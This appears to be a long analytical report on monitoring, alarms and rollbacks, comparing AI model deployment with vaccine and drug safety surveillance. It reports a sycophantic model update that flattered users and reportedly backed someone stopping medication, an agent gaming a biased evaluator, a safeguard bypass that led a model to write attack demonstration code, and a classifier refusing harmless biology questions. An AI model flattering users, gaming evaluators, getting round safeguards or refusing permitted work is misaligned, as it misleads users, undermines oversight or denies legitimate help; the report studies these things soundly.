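Rollback did not help even in the test designed to show its value. Sadeghian and colleagues corrupted the airline data subtly enough that the automatic data check caught only 0.5% of the affected inputs. In 22 of 30 runs, the trial triggered rollbacks for poor performance after the corruption began. The three-response policy scored about 25,800 points lower than the policy that retrained at every alarm, or nearly five points for every 100 predictions. The researchers attribute similar losses on a more obviously corrupted version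 of the data to small training sets and to a decision tree that handled flight numbers badly, so the result is weak evidence about rollback for other kinds of model.

The policy avoided needless retraining. Across 30 runs on the electricity data with sudden drift, it retrained 60 times before the added drift, compared with 510 times for retraining at every alarm. Some of those early retrainings may have been justified, because the original data also contain drift.

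### What an accuracy score leaves out

In these experiments, every wrong prediction counts as one unit of loss. That is reasonable for electricity prices, but it gives too little weight to rare, severe failures. Suppose a new model is right 1 percentage point more often but gives dangerous advice 10 more times per million answers. Over a million answers, the better accuracy raises the score by 10,000 units, and the dangerous advice lowers it by 10. The two effects would balance only if each dangerous answer counted as much as 1,000 ordinary errors. The software that Sadeghian and colleagues released can assign different weights to different errors, but their experiments did not use this option.

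Changing the costs would not make the trial sensitive to rare failures. Its two stages compare 900 labelled predictions. If a model fails 20 times per million predictions, the chance of seeing any failure in 900 is about 2%. A trial of this length can detect a model that is broadly worse, but it would almost always miss dangerous failures this rare. Removing the trial raised the score, but that doesn't show that an operator worried about rare harm should release models without one. It also gives no evidence that a short trial would prevent such harm.

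### When the evaluator is biased

An AI agent may rewrite its own instructions, memory or tools, and an automatic evaluator may then decide whether to keep the change. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* studies how errors in that evaluator affect the decision. It defines three quantities for each proposed update:

measured gain = true gain + evaluator bias + chance error

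The true gain is the average improvement according to a trusted reference, such as a panel of human reviewers. The evaluator's bias can differ between updates, since an agent might learn to write in a style that the evaluator scores highly. A naive rule accepts an update when the measured gain is convincingly above a threshold, without accounting for this possibility.

The paper illustrates the danger with a simulation in which the evaluator is too favourable to updates, by an amount that differs between them.

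Collecting more data does not protect the naive rule from bias. For scores that run from 0 to 1, a single 5% test based on Hoeffding's inequality has a safety margin of 0.035 with 5,000 cases and 0.009 with 80,000. A useless update with a bias of 0.25 has a measured gain of about 0.25, so the test would give a lower bound on the true gain of 0.22 with the smaller sample and 0.24 with the larger one. As with a more visible report button, extra data shrink the margin but do not remove the bias.

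The proposed remedy is to score a separate sample with both the evaluator and the trusted reference, estimate the bias for each update and subtract it, with a margin for error. This takes many trusted scores. The difference between the two measured gains can range from −2 to 2, twice the range of a gain, so the same margin requires four times as many cases. For a margin of 0.05 in a single 5% test, the operator needs about 2,400 cases to measure the gain and 9,600 to measure the bias.

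An operator with 9,600 trusted scores could also compare the two versions directly on those scores, without the evaluator, with a margin of only 0.025. Under Hoeffding's inequality, using trusted scores to estimate the evaluator's bias is therefore never better than using them for this direct comparison. Estimating the bias could become worthwhile with a bound that narrows when the evaluator and the reference usually agree.

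The framework also guards against slow decline by comparing protected abilities with a fixed reference version and limiting the total loss when operators replace that reference. A rule that only required each update to be no more than 1 point worse than the previous version would let ten updates make the agent 10 points worse. The paper describes its simulation as a stylised statistical experiment and reports no test on a real agent.

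### Sequential tests for software releases

Companies that release ordinary software use trials much like the one in Retrain-Alert-Rollback. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, by Lindon and colleagues at Netflix, presents an anytime-valid test for such trials, so engineers can compare the new and old versions continuously and stop as soon as the new one looks worse.

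This is a better statistical basis for a rollback than a fixed margin that the operator checks repeatedly. But it works best for measurements that software can record in every session, such as loading time. A session in which an AI model gives a harmful answer usually looks like any other completed session in the logs, unless a user complains or a filter catches the answer.

### Audits that search for failures

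*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets an auditor choose each test case after seeing the earlier results. The auditor tests the hypothesis that the model performs acceptably in every group of inputs above a minimum size. At each step, the auditor picks a group in which they suspect the model performs poorly, draws a random case from it and scores the answer. The auditor measures the evidence against the hypothesis with a running product of likelihood ratios, as in Wald's sequential test, and can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level when the product reaches 20.

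Suppose the model should be right at least 99% of the time in every group, and the auditor suspects that it is right only 90% of the time in one group. Each failure in that group then multiplies the evidence against the 99% hypothesis by 0.10/0.01, or 10, and each success multiplies it by 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. Two failures in 18 cases are enough to reject that hypothesis. If the auditor is right, the test will take two or three dozen cases on average. Zhou and colleagues report that their tests sometimes reached a conclusion with as few as 20 observations, and did so faster than audits planned in advance.

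This could make failure reports useful despite their bias. Suppose complaints suggest that a model gives dangerous answers about one medicine, a topic that comes up in 1 of every 10,000 sessions. If the model fails in 10% of those sessions, the overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000, which is too low to detect with an ordinary random sample unless the sample is very large. The operator could use the complaints to choose the topic and then test the model on fresh, randomly drawn questions about it. The false alarm guarantee would still hold because the complaints would not count as evidence. The minimum group size would have to be small enough for this topic to qualify as a group.

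Such an audit shows that a group of inputs has a high failure rate, but not how often users meet the failure or whether the new model is worse than the old one. The operator could compare the two models by giving them the same inputs. Passing the audit is weaker evidence than failing it. Zhou and colleagues add a separate test of whether the auditor's search is likely to succeed, but they warn against calling a model safe in general just because a weak auditor found no failures.

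*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* covers failures that nobody has thought to search for. Its method limits the chance that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen. I. J. Good's classical estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If five kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 1,000 sessions, the estimate is 0.5%.

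The new method turns this idea into an anytime-valid upper limit, and the developer stops testing when the limit is low enough. On records of real sessions with coding agents, its limits were lower, and so more informative, than those from Good's method, with or without a correction for repeated looks. In an extension, a language model does much of the grading while people check enough cases to keep the guarantee. However, the method does not account for severity, so a misspelled file name and a deleted database each count as one kind of failure. It also needs sessions drawn at random from expected use or from a source whose difference from expected use is known.

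### Rare failures that few users report

The biggest difference between these experiments and the monitoring of failure reports is how common the failures are. Drift2Act tries to keep the error rate below 20%, whereas the old model in the running example fails in 1 session per 100,000 if users report a tenth of its failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, an operator would need about 300,000 randomly chosen sessions with no failures. Drift2Act's formula would require about 280 billion sessions, because the margin from Hoeffding's inequality doesn't shrink when failures are rare. To use a similar gate for rare harm, an operator would have to replace that bound.

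The data in these experiments are also much more complete than real failure reports. In Retrain-Alert-Rollback, every label eventually arrives, and in Drift2Act, the program can request the label of any recent prediction. Neither experiment includes failures that users never notice, a news story that doubles the number of complaints, or a reviewer who rejects a report two weeks later.

Researchers could add these faults to the existing streams. They could show the monitoring rule only one in ten errors, raise that to two in ten from a chosen date without changing the model, and count the needless rollbacks that follow. They could repeat the test with a real rise in errors at the same date and measure how many more failures occur before the rule acts.

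## What vaccine, drug and device monitoring has found in practice

In the machine-learning experiments, researchers could check every prediction against a correct answer. Since 2005, vaccine monitors have run sequential tests on live medical records that are late, incomplete and sometimes miscoded, and officials have had to decide how to respond to the alarms.

### How the Vaccine Safety Datalink works

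Before the Vaccine Safety Datalink began live monitoring, its researchers replayed old records as if the data had arrived week by week. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, they chose two vaccines whose risks they already knew. One was the rotavirus vaccine withdrawn in 1999, which could cause intussusception, a blockage in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. They detected this harm fairly easily. The other was the older whooping cough vaccine, which at first looked safer than its replacement because of the improved data collection described earlier. The replacement's lower seizure risk appeared only after they adjusted for the trend in recorded seizures, and if they hadn't already known about it, they might have blamed the safer vaccine.

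Vaccine monitors found that the SPRT's results can depend on the chosen rate ratio. For one new childhood vaccine, the test gave opposite conclusions depending on whether it was set to detect a 20% increase in the adverse event rate or a doubling. The biostatistician Martin Kulldorff developed MaxSPRT in response.

To keep the weekly updates fast, each health organisation prepares only five to ten variables, such as the number of people vaccinated and the number with each diagnosis, by age and sex. Researchers who see an alarm want more detail, but adding it to the routine data would slow every later update.

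*Rapid Generation of Vaccine Safety Evidence During COVID-19* (Klein, 2023) describes how the Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored COVID-19 vaccines among about 12.5 million people, or 4% of the US population, for 23 serious conditions. For most conditions, it compared people in the first three weeks after a dose with similar people who, on the same calendar day, were in the fourth to sixth week after theirs. Both groups had chosen to be vaccinated, and any seasonal change affected them equally.

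For some conditions, reviewers read each patient's record, usually within a week, and removed cases that had begun before vaccination. A fuller review followed, so a count could fall from one week to the next. The share of cases that reviewers confirmed varied widely. They confirmed 79 of 95 possible cases of heart inflammation in young adults in the week after an mRNA vaccine (Pfizer's or Moderna's), but only 36 of 78 possible cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after mRNA vaccines and 11 of 22 after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. An AI operator should likewise expect the share of false reports to differ for each kind of failure.

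### Ten alarms, one of them real

*Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports results from the Datalink's first years of live monitoring. Over three years, the programme monitored five vaccines for five to seven conditions each in a population of 9.2 million. It raised ten alarms. Researchers investigated them and judged nine spurious, while the other led to a change in national vaccination policy.

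Chance explains only a small part of this. Monitoring five vaccines for five to seven conditions each takes 25 to 35 tests, and if every test had a 5% false alarm rate, chance would produce one or two false alarms. Yih and colleagues list other causes, including imprecise background rates, changes in coding or in true disease rates over time, unsuitable comparison groups and wrong diagnoses in the records. They say they have since corrected some of these problems but that others are unavoidable.

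With only ten alarms, the long-run share that are genuine could be anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. If it were 10%, an alarm alone would not justify even a restriction, because under the losses assumed earlier, restriction made sense only above 20%.

The Global Vaccine Data Network's *Vaccine safety signals* identifies the alarm for febrile seizures (seizures brought on by fever) as the genuine one. A combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and varicella (chickenpox) caused the seizures. Children who received it had about twice the seizure risk of children who received the varicella vaccine as a separate injection (ratio 1.98, 95% interval 1.43 to 2.73). The extra seizures peaked 7 to 10 days after vaccination. The harm was plausible because an earlier Datalink study had linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to seizures.

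The separate injections were an easy alternative. The CDC recommended them for the first dose in children aged 12 to 47 months, unless a parent preferred the combined vaccine. This restricted the combined vaccine's use without removing it from the market, and fewer of the children at risk received it.

The weekly tests have also helped officials decide to keep a vaccine in use. In 2005, doctors reported a small cluster of Guillain-Barré cases after a new meningitis vaccine. The Datalink found no increase, and vaccination continued. But the number of vaccinated people was still small, so officials concluded they needed a much larger study.

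### A late alarm and a missed one

Myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, is a rare effect of mRNA vaccines, mostly in young men. The Datalink's main test was slow to detect it. According to the National Academies' *Vaccine Risk Monitoring and Evaluation* (2025), the test had not triggered an alert by 12 June 2021, when the ratio for everyone aged 12 and over was only slightly above 1. Among people aged 12 to 39, the ratio was already 3.5. The FDA added a warning to both vaccines on 25 June.

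Klein dates the alarm for the whole population to August 2021, after 138 cases and with a ratio of 1.72, so the main test raised its alarm five to ten weeks after the warning. The many older people, whose risk had hardly changed, diluted the effect. An operator that pools all users can similarly miss a failure concentrated in one group, though testing each group separately produces more false alarms.

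The Vaccine Safety Datalink's main test never raised an alarm for Guillain-Barré syndrome after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Of the 11 confirmed cases, 9 began within three weeks of the dose. The rate was 21 times as high as after mRNA vaccines, and the FDA had issued a warning in July 2021. But the main test compared recipients in the first three weeks after their dose with other recipients in their fourth to sixth week, and this gave a ratio of 6.0 with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 148. A ratio that high would occur by chance 8% of the time. To keep the false alarm rate below 5% over two years, the test raised an alarm only when that probability was below 0.48%.

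With so few cases, almost no result could have met that standard. If the two periods had equal exposure, a split of 9 cases to 1 would occur by chance 1.1% of the time, which is too often to meet it. A comparison with unvaccinated people gave a ratio of 10.6 (interval 5.2 to 20.2), but it used unreviewed diagnoses and was not part of the sequential test. The stricter comparison group reduced bias but left too few cases to detect a large increase in a rare disease.

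### A national replay in Korea

*Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* covers more than 43 million people aged 12 and over who received the original vaccines, and 6.4 million who received the later bivalent boosters, which targeted two versions of the virus. The researchers linked the national vaccination register to insurance claims and replayed the data month by month with MaxSPRT, using only claims that had arrived by each date.

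The researchers tested for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), myocarditis and heart attack, with colonic diverticulitis, a bowel inflammation, as a negative control. They based the expected counts on 2018 or 2019, whichever year had the lower rate, and required at least two cases for an alarm. They ran separate tests for each age group, type of vaccine and dose.

| Condition | Alarms | Alarms that remained after adjusting for the time of year |
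|---|---|---|
| Anaphylaxis | 12 | 10 |
| Myocarditis | 9 | 9 |
| Heart attack | 0 | 0 |
| Colonic diverticulitis (negative control) | 0 | 0 |

The first myocarditis alarm came on 30 September 2021, for the first two mRNA doses in people aged 18 to 39. Eleven cases had occurred after the first dose, about seven times the expected number. Korea's disease control agency recognised myocarditis as an effect of mRNA vaccines five and a half months later, on 14 March 2022. For a protein-based vaccine, the alarm came six months before the agency's decision. The tests gave no earlier warning of anaphylaxis, because the agency had accepted the link before vaccination began.

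Live monitoring would have gained less than the five and a half months suggest. The alarm date came three months after the FDA's warning, and Korean doctors had heard about the problem from abroad before most young adults there were vaccinated. The researchers acknowledge that this news may have led doctors to diagnose myocarditis more often. The negative control can't rule that out, because news about heart inflammation wouldn't lead doctors to diagnose more bowel disease.

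Ratios based on two or three cases were often far too high. For anaphylaxis after the first mRNA dose in people aged 18 to 39, the ratio was 67 at the alarm, with 2 cases, and 17 at the end, with 133. After the second dose of a viral vector vaccine in people aged 40 to 64, the ratio fell from 29 to 2, and that alarm was one of the two that disappeared after the seasonal adjustment. A test that stops at the first extreme result tends to stop when the count is unusually high, so an operator should not judge the size of a problem by the ratio on the day of the alarm.

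Each of the two alarms for the protein-based vaccine was also based on two cases, and the researchers used diagnosis codes without reading medical records. If a reviewer had rejected either case behind an alarm, the test would not have raised that alarm at that point. The researchers did not correct for the number of groups tested, and they describe the results as hypotheses for further study.

### Heart surgery in Massachusetts

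Sequential tests can also monitor hospitals. In *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* (2011), Matheny, Normand and colleagues tested DELTA, their program for monitoring new devices, drugs and treatments. They applied it to 23,020 coronary bypass operations in Massachusetts between 2002 and 2007, looking for hospitals where the odds of death within 30 days were at least double the expected odds.

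Some hospitals treat sicker patients, so the program first estimated each patient's probability of death, p, from factors such as age, diabetes and kidney failure. It then updated an SPRT after every operation:

patient dies: add ln 2 − ln(1 + p)

patient survives: subtract ln(1 + p)

A death adds 0.67 if the patient's risk was 2%, but 0.51 if it was 20%. Survival subtracts 0.02 at 2% risk and 0.18 at 20%. With the error rates that Matheny and colleagues chose, the alarm threshold is 2.89, the same as in the running example. An AI operator could adjust for the type of request in the same way, so that a new model wouldn't look worse just because users gave it harder tasks.

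The state's annual analysis, used as the reference standard, found excess deaths at one hospital in one year and at another in four. DELTA raised an alarm in all five of those hospital-years. It also raised one false alarm, in 2002, when the program had the least data for estimating patients' risks. Matheny and colleagues reported that DELTA raised no alarm in 79 of the 80 hospital-years without excess deaths, but they examined 83 hospital-years in total, which leaves 78 without excess deaths, so the figure should be 77 of 78.

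Detecting all five hospital-years is a good result, but the test was small. Even if the five were independent, the result would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 48%, and four of them came from one hospital. Correctness was also judged by another statistical analysis of the same deaths, not by an inspection of the care.

DELTA's main advantage is speed. For the hospital identified in four years, the public learned of the first year's excess deaths only two years or more after the operations. DELTA could have alerted the hospital much sooner. Repeated findings of excess deaths led to a temporary suspension of its heart surgery programme. But the test of DELTA used records that state reviewers had already checked, and Matheny and colleagues warn that a live system without those checks would be less accurate.

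### Individual reports usually came first

Sequential tests were rarely the first to reveal a new harm. Serradell and colleagues, who write from the vaccine manufacturers' perspective, reviewed the 2021 minutes of the European Medicines Agency's safety committee. All the alarms the committee identified for COVID-19 vaccines had begun with individual cases that seemed to deserve a closer look, and none had come from comparing observed with expected counts. The manufacturers' own comparisons produced some raised ratios, but further assessment did not confirm that any of them reflected a harm of the vaccine.

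The National Academies credit the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which collects voluntary reports, with detecting anaphylaxis within a week of the first COVID-19 vaccinations. VAERS also detected myocarditis, Guillain-Barré syndrome and the clotting disorder linked to the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Staff reviewed the serious reports every day, and a doctor who reads a case can notice an unusual combination of symptoms that no one had thought to count.

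VAERS also has a rule that doesn't require exposure data. The monitors divide the share of a vaccine's reports that mention a condition by the same share for other vaccines. They treat the result as a possible alarm if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared value is at least 4, which means chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. If 4% of complaints about a new AI model concerned medical advice, compared with 2% for older models, the ratio would be 2. The rule worked poorly for COVID-19 vaccines because people were reporting so much more than before. The monitors relied mainly on reports per dose instead, which they could calculate because the government had required providers to record every dose.

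Drug regulators also check reports against a second source. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence* describes reports of abnormal uterine bleeding in women taking oral anticoagulants, which prevent blood clots. Clinical trials had included few women of reproductive age. The FDA checked the reports against health records, found more severe bleeding among users of the drugs, and added the risk to the prescribing information.

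### Three decisions about vaccines

Case counts alone don't explain what officials did in the three best-known US decisions. The figures below are the ones the agencies had when they acted or made the alarm public.

| | Rotavirus vaccine, July 1999 | Johnson & Johnson vaccine, April 2021 | Pfizer bivalent booster, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected harm | Intussusception | Blood clots with low platelets | Stroke in people aged 65 and over |
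| Source of the alarm | Voluntary reports | Voluntary reports | Weekly Datalink test |
| Cases | 15 | 6 | 130 |
| Doses | About 1.5 million | About 6.8 million | About 550,000 |
| Cases per million doses | 10 | 0.9 | 236 |
| First response | Suspension | Pause of ten days | Use continued |

The vaccine with the most cases per dose stayed in use, even though the one with the fewest was paused. The rates are not directly comparable, because voluntary reports miss many cases that health records usually capture. The background rates also differ greatly, since strokes are common in older people and the clotting disorder is extremely rare.

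In July 1999, the CDC paused use of a rotavirus vaccine after reports that 15 infants had developed intussusception, which can require surgery. Twelve of them fell ill within a week of a dose, and the CDC calculated that chance alone would produce 14 to 16 such cases. But doctors report only some cases, and these were concentrated soon after vaccination, mostly after the first dose. Trials before licensing had also suggested a possible link, and a summer pause carried little risk because rotavirus spreads mainly in winter. Later studies found that the risk of intussusception was more than 20 times as high 3 to 14 days after vaccination, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October. By then, over 500,000 infants had received it.

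The CDC and the FDA recommended pausing the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 13 April 2021, after six women under 50 developed an unusual combination of blood clots and low platelets and one of them died. European regulators had already found the same combination after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which used similar technology. Heparin, the usual treatment for clots, could make the condition worse, so the agencies also needed time to warn doctors. Americans could still receive an mRNA vaccine during the pause.

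On 23 April, after a search had raised the number of cases to 15 in about 8 million doses, the agencies lifted the pause and added a warning. In December 2021 the CDC's advisory committee recommended mRNA vaccines over the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. Klein reports that the Johnson & Johnson vaccine has not been recommended since May 2022, so it was effectively withdrawn about a year after the pause.

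The stroke alarm came from the most rigorous of the three sources but had the least effect. When the CDC and the FDA announced it on 13 January 2023, they said they had found no increase in strokes in Medicare records, veterans' health records, voluntary reports, Pfizer's own database or data from other countries. The original mRNA vaccines hadn't triggered a stroke alarm in the Datalink after almost 12 million doses. Stopping the booster in midwinter would also have left older people, who were most at risk from COVID-19, with less protection. The agencies judged a real risk very unlikely and left their advice unchanged.

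These choices fit the break-even rule. In 1999 and 2021, the harm was severe, and a pause carried little risk because the disease was out of season or alternatives were available. In 2023, a needless withdrawal could have led to deaths, and the second sources had lowered the probability that the harm was real.

### From alarm to action

The usual sequence is an alarm, a check of the data, a second analysis and a decision. The US response to myocarditis is the best documented example:

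| Date in 2021 | Step |
|---|---|
| April | A CDC working group first discusses myocarditis as a concern |
| 17 May | The group finds that the rate of reports is consistent with the background rate |
| 24 May | Voluntary reports exceed the expected number at ages 16 to 24, but the Datalink shows no difference |
| 12 June | The Datalink's ratio for ages 12 to 39 is 3.5 |
| 23 June | The advisory committee decides that the benefits still outweigh the risk |
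| 25 June | The FDA adds a warning |

The second analysis took about three weeks and the decision another two. The whole process took two to three months from the first discussion. Israel's health ministry had begun its own active monitoring for myocarditis in February.

The number of people at risk grew during the investigation. Between 10 and 12 May, the FDA and the advisory committee extended Pfizer's vaccine to ages 12 to 15, although the working group had already begun to discuss myocarditis. Klein later reported that boys aged 12 to 17 had the highest myocarditis rates. An AI operator could avoid a similar problem by waiting to add new users until it has investigated an open concern.

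The stroke alarm first appeared in November or December 2022, two to ten weeks before the public announcement. In 1999 and April 2021, officials reversed the usual order by stopping vaccination before they completed the second analysis. Under the earlier loss calculations, stopping first is the better choice when the probability of harm is high or the second analysis would take too long.

An AI company could complete most of these steps faster, because it has its own usage logs and can rerun a reported prompt in minutes. Its reviewers could still need days to confirm an unusual failure, and a second data source takes preparation. Klein says that comparisons with unvaccinated people were kept "on the shelf" in case a concern arose, but that staff rarely had time to examine them. The Datalink's methods were also so hard to explain that it was difficult to present results at short notice.

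### Harms that no alarm caught

Researchers can count how many alarms were false, but to count the harms the tests missed, they would need a complete list of the vaccines' real harms from some other source. They know the tests missed the Guillain-Barré cases after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine only because voluntary reports and other comparisons revealed the problem.

Some harms are too rare for the Datalink to detect reliably. It covers 4% of the US population, and if those people had received 4% of the Johnson & Johnson doses, there is a 78% chance that its data would have included none of the first six clotting cases. The National Academies say that detecting harms rarer than 1 in 100,000 requires data from several countries. Even an adequate system can be slow. In simulations reported in *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, monitoring most often detected a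 raised risk of febrile seizures after two months and of Guillain-Barré syndrome after six, and it missed the raised risk of Guillain-Barré in 10% of runs.

Other harms may not be on the list of monitored conditions. The Datalink added two clotting disorders to its COVID-19 list only after concerns about them had emerged elsewhere. Later surveillance and public reports also raised concerns about tinnitus and menstrual changes.

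Monitoring can miss a slow harm even if it is on the list. The Datalink's main COVID-19 test assumed that the risk was higher in the first three weeks after vaccination than in the next three. If a vaccine doubled the rate of a disease for all six weeks, the ratio of the rates in the two periods would stay at 1 however many cases occurred.

Investigators may also wrongly dismiss a genuine alarm. Suling and Pigeot warn that screening out implausible or already known alarms can also remove real ones. The Datalink judged nine alarms spurious on the evidence of its own investigation.

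There is even less evidence from live sequential monitoring of ordinary drugs. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* found no published use of the Datalink's weekly approach for medicines other than vaccines. Patients may take a drug for years, and harms such as cancer or kidney damage can appear long after they start. Vaccination, by contrast, is brief and usually reaches many healthy people quickly, so any acute reactions soon show up. The painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), which raised the risk of heart attacks, stayed on the US market until 2004, although some researchers have argued that the danger was visible in the data up to four years earlier.

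## How AI models have been restricted or withdrawn

When US officials paused the vaccines, they knew how many cases doctors had reported and roughly how many doses people had received. AI companies have published far less about their decisions. In the four cases below, only one account includes the number of reports behind the decision, which was based on a single report.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

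OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI says the update also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), one person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine.

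OpenAI hasn't published the number of complaints. It monitored usage and feedback for two days after the release and by Sunday 27 April had concluded that the model's behaviour wasn't good enough. OpenAI probably had enough data, since 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. If the old version had drawn 100 complaints about flattery a day, MaxSPRT would typically have detected within hours that the rate had doubled.

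None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy, so it had no baseline rate to compare with the new one. The results of the tests it did run were generally good. It also ran an A/B test, which compares two versions on different users, and the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called that decision wrong.

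The ratings misled OpenAI because they measured whether users liked an answer. A user who is told that a bad plan is brilliant may well give a thumbs-up, so sycophancy can raise the score. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which it believes helped weaken the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The test therefore had the same bias as the training, and a larger test would only have measured users' approval more precisely.

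Complaints have a similar weakness, since a user who enjoys the flattery has no reason to report it.

OpenAI made the decision itself and acted in two steps. Late on Sunday 27 April, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday 28 April, it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users got the earlier version back first and paying users were to follow later on 29 April.

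Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, doubted that a prompt could remove flattery the model had learned in training. OpenAI gives no figures on how well the new prompt worked. But the change was quick and easy to make, so it was justified at a lower probability of harm than a rollback would be.

By 26 April, The Decoder had reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the model still "glazes too much", slang for excessive flattery. If the old version also flattered users, a few screenshots could not show that flattery had become more common.

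### Claude Fable 5, June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon found a way to bypass some of those safeguards. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating an attack on one of them.

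The US government acted after learning of this single report. Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, and the letter gave no details of the security concern, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the directive, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes this as the first time government intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

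The directive barred only foreign nationals from using the two models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, recommends that AI companies consider whether they need controls for checking users' nationality. An operator that can't tell which users a restriction covers has to withdraw the model from everyone, so a false alarm does more harm.

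Anthropic compared Fable 5 with other models after the suspension. It reports that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could produce the same demonstration. It concludes that the bypass gave access only to routine defensive security work. Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and most of the government's argument is unpublished.

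The government allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to screen requests and answers, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks something, Fable 5's users see a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

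The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. As a safety margin, Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it had already made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Days after the model's return, users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks. The tradeoff between false alarms and missed harm was now being made for each request rather than for the whole model.

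### Why a count-based rule doesn't fit the Fable 5 case

The sequential tests check whether failures have become more frequent in ordinary use. Amazon's researchers had a working bypass, and one success proves that a bypass exists. Their result also wasn't drawn at random from users' sessions, so there is no expected count to compare it with. Requiring three or four reports before an alarm would have meant waiting for other people to find the same technique, and some of them might have been attackers.

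The decision depends instead on M, the amount of harm a suspension would prevent in the break-even rule. If attackers can get the same help from eight other models, suspending Mythos 5 prevents very little harm, so M is close to zero and even certainty that the bypass works would not justify a suspension. If the bypass had given attackers abilities that only Mythos 5 has, M could have been large enough to justify suspending the model on one unconfirmed report.

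Comparing the model with others was therefore the most useful check available, and it could have been quick because it only required running the same tasks on the other models. The government may also have feared that the technique would work on more dangerous tasks, which the comparison would not have tested.

### Three faults in Claude, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults in the software that runs its models. The models had not changed, so rolling back to an earlier model on the same servers would not necessarily have helped.

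| Fault | Began | Models and requests affected | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong type of server | 5 August | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix from 4 September |
| Stray output, such as Thai characters in English answers | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4; share not published | Rollback on 2 September |
| The most probable next word sometimes dropped out | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3; share not published | Rollback on 4 September for Haiku 3.5 and 12 September for Opus 3 |

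Users began to report worse answers in early August. Anthropic doesn't say how many did, but says it could hardly distinguish their reports from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, after the reports had persisted and become more frequent.

A calculation shows why the first fault was so hard to see. If a misrouted request is ten times as likely as a normal one to produce a complaint, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises total complaints by only 7%. A single test at the 5% level would need about 1,200 expected complaints to detect that rise 80% of the time. At the 16% peak, complaints would be 2.4 times as frequent as normal, and five or six expected complaints would be enough.

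Real complaints would also have varied more than the Poisson model allows. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to stay on that server, so one person could have many bad answers in a row while others had none. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message during this period (Claude Code is Anthropic's programming tool). If one person can send ten reports about the same fault, a Poisson threshold will produce too many false alarms. Counting the users who complain instead of the complaints would reduce this problem.

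Anthropic had little from its own evaluations to compare the complaints with. The evaluations were noisy, and they missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. On a test of 1,000 questions that a model answers with 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that misrouted 0.8% of requests would lower the score by at most 0.8 points, even if every misrouted request turned a right answer into a wrong one. The company also tried changes on small groups of users first, but this did not prevent any of the three faults.

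Finding the cause took longer because the faults overlapped. Each produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random decline. Negative reports rose sharply on 29 August, the day of a routine change in how Anthropic distributed requests among its servers. The change had greatly increased the number of misrouted requests, but engineers didn't immediately connect it to the reports. A CUSUM could have dated the rise, but engineers would have needed a log that included routine changes to identify the one responsible. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited their access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback.

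The company took 30 days to begin fixing the first fault, 8 days to reverse the second and 9 or 10 to reverse the third on Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the third fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution, which is reasonable when a rollback has few drawbacks.

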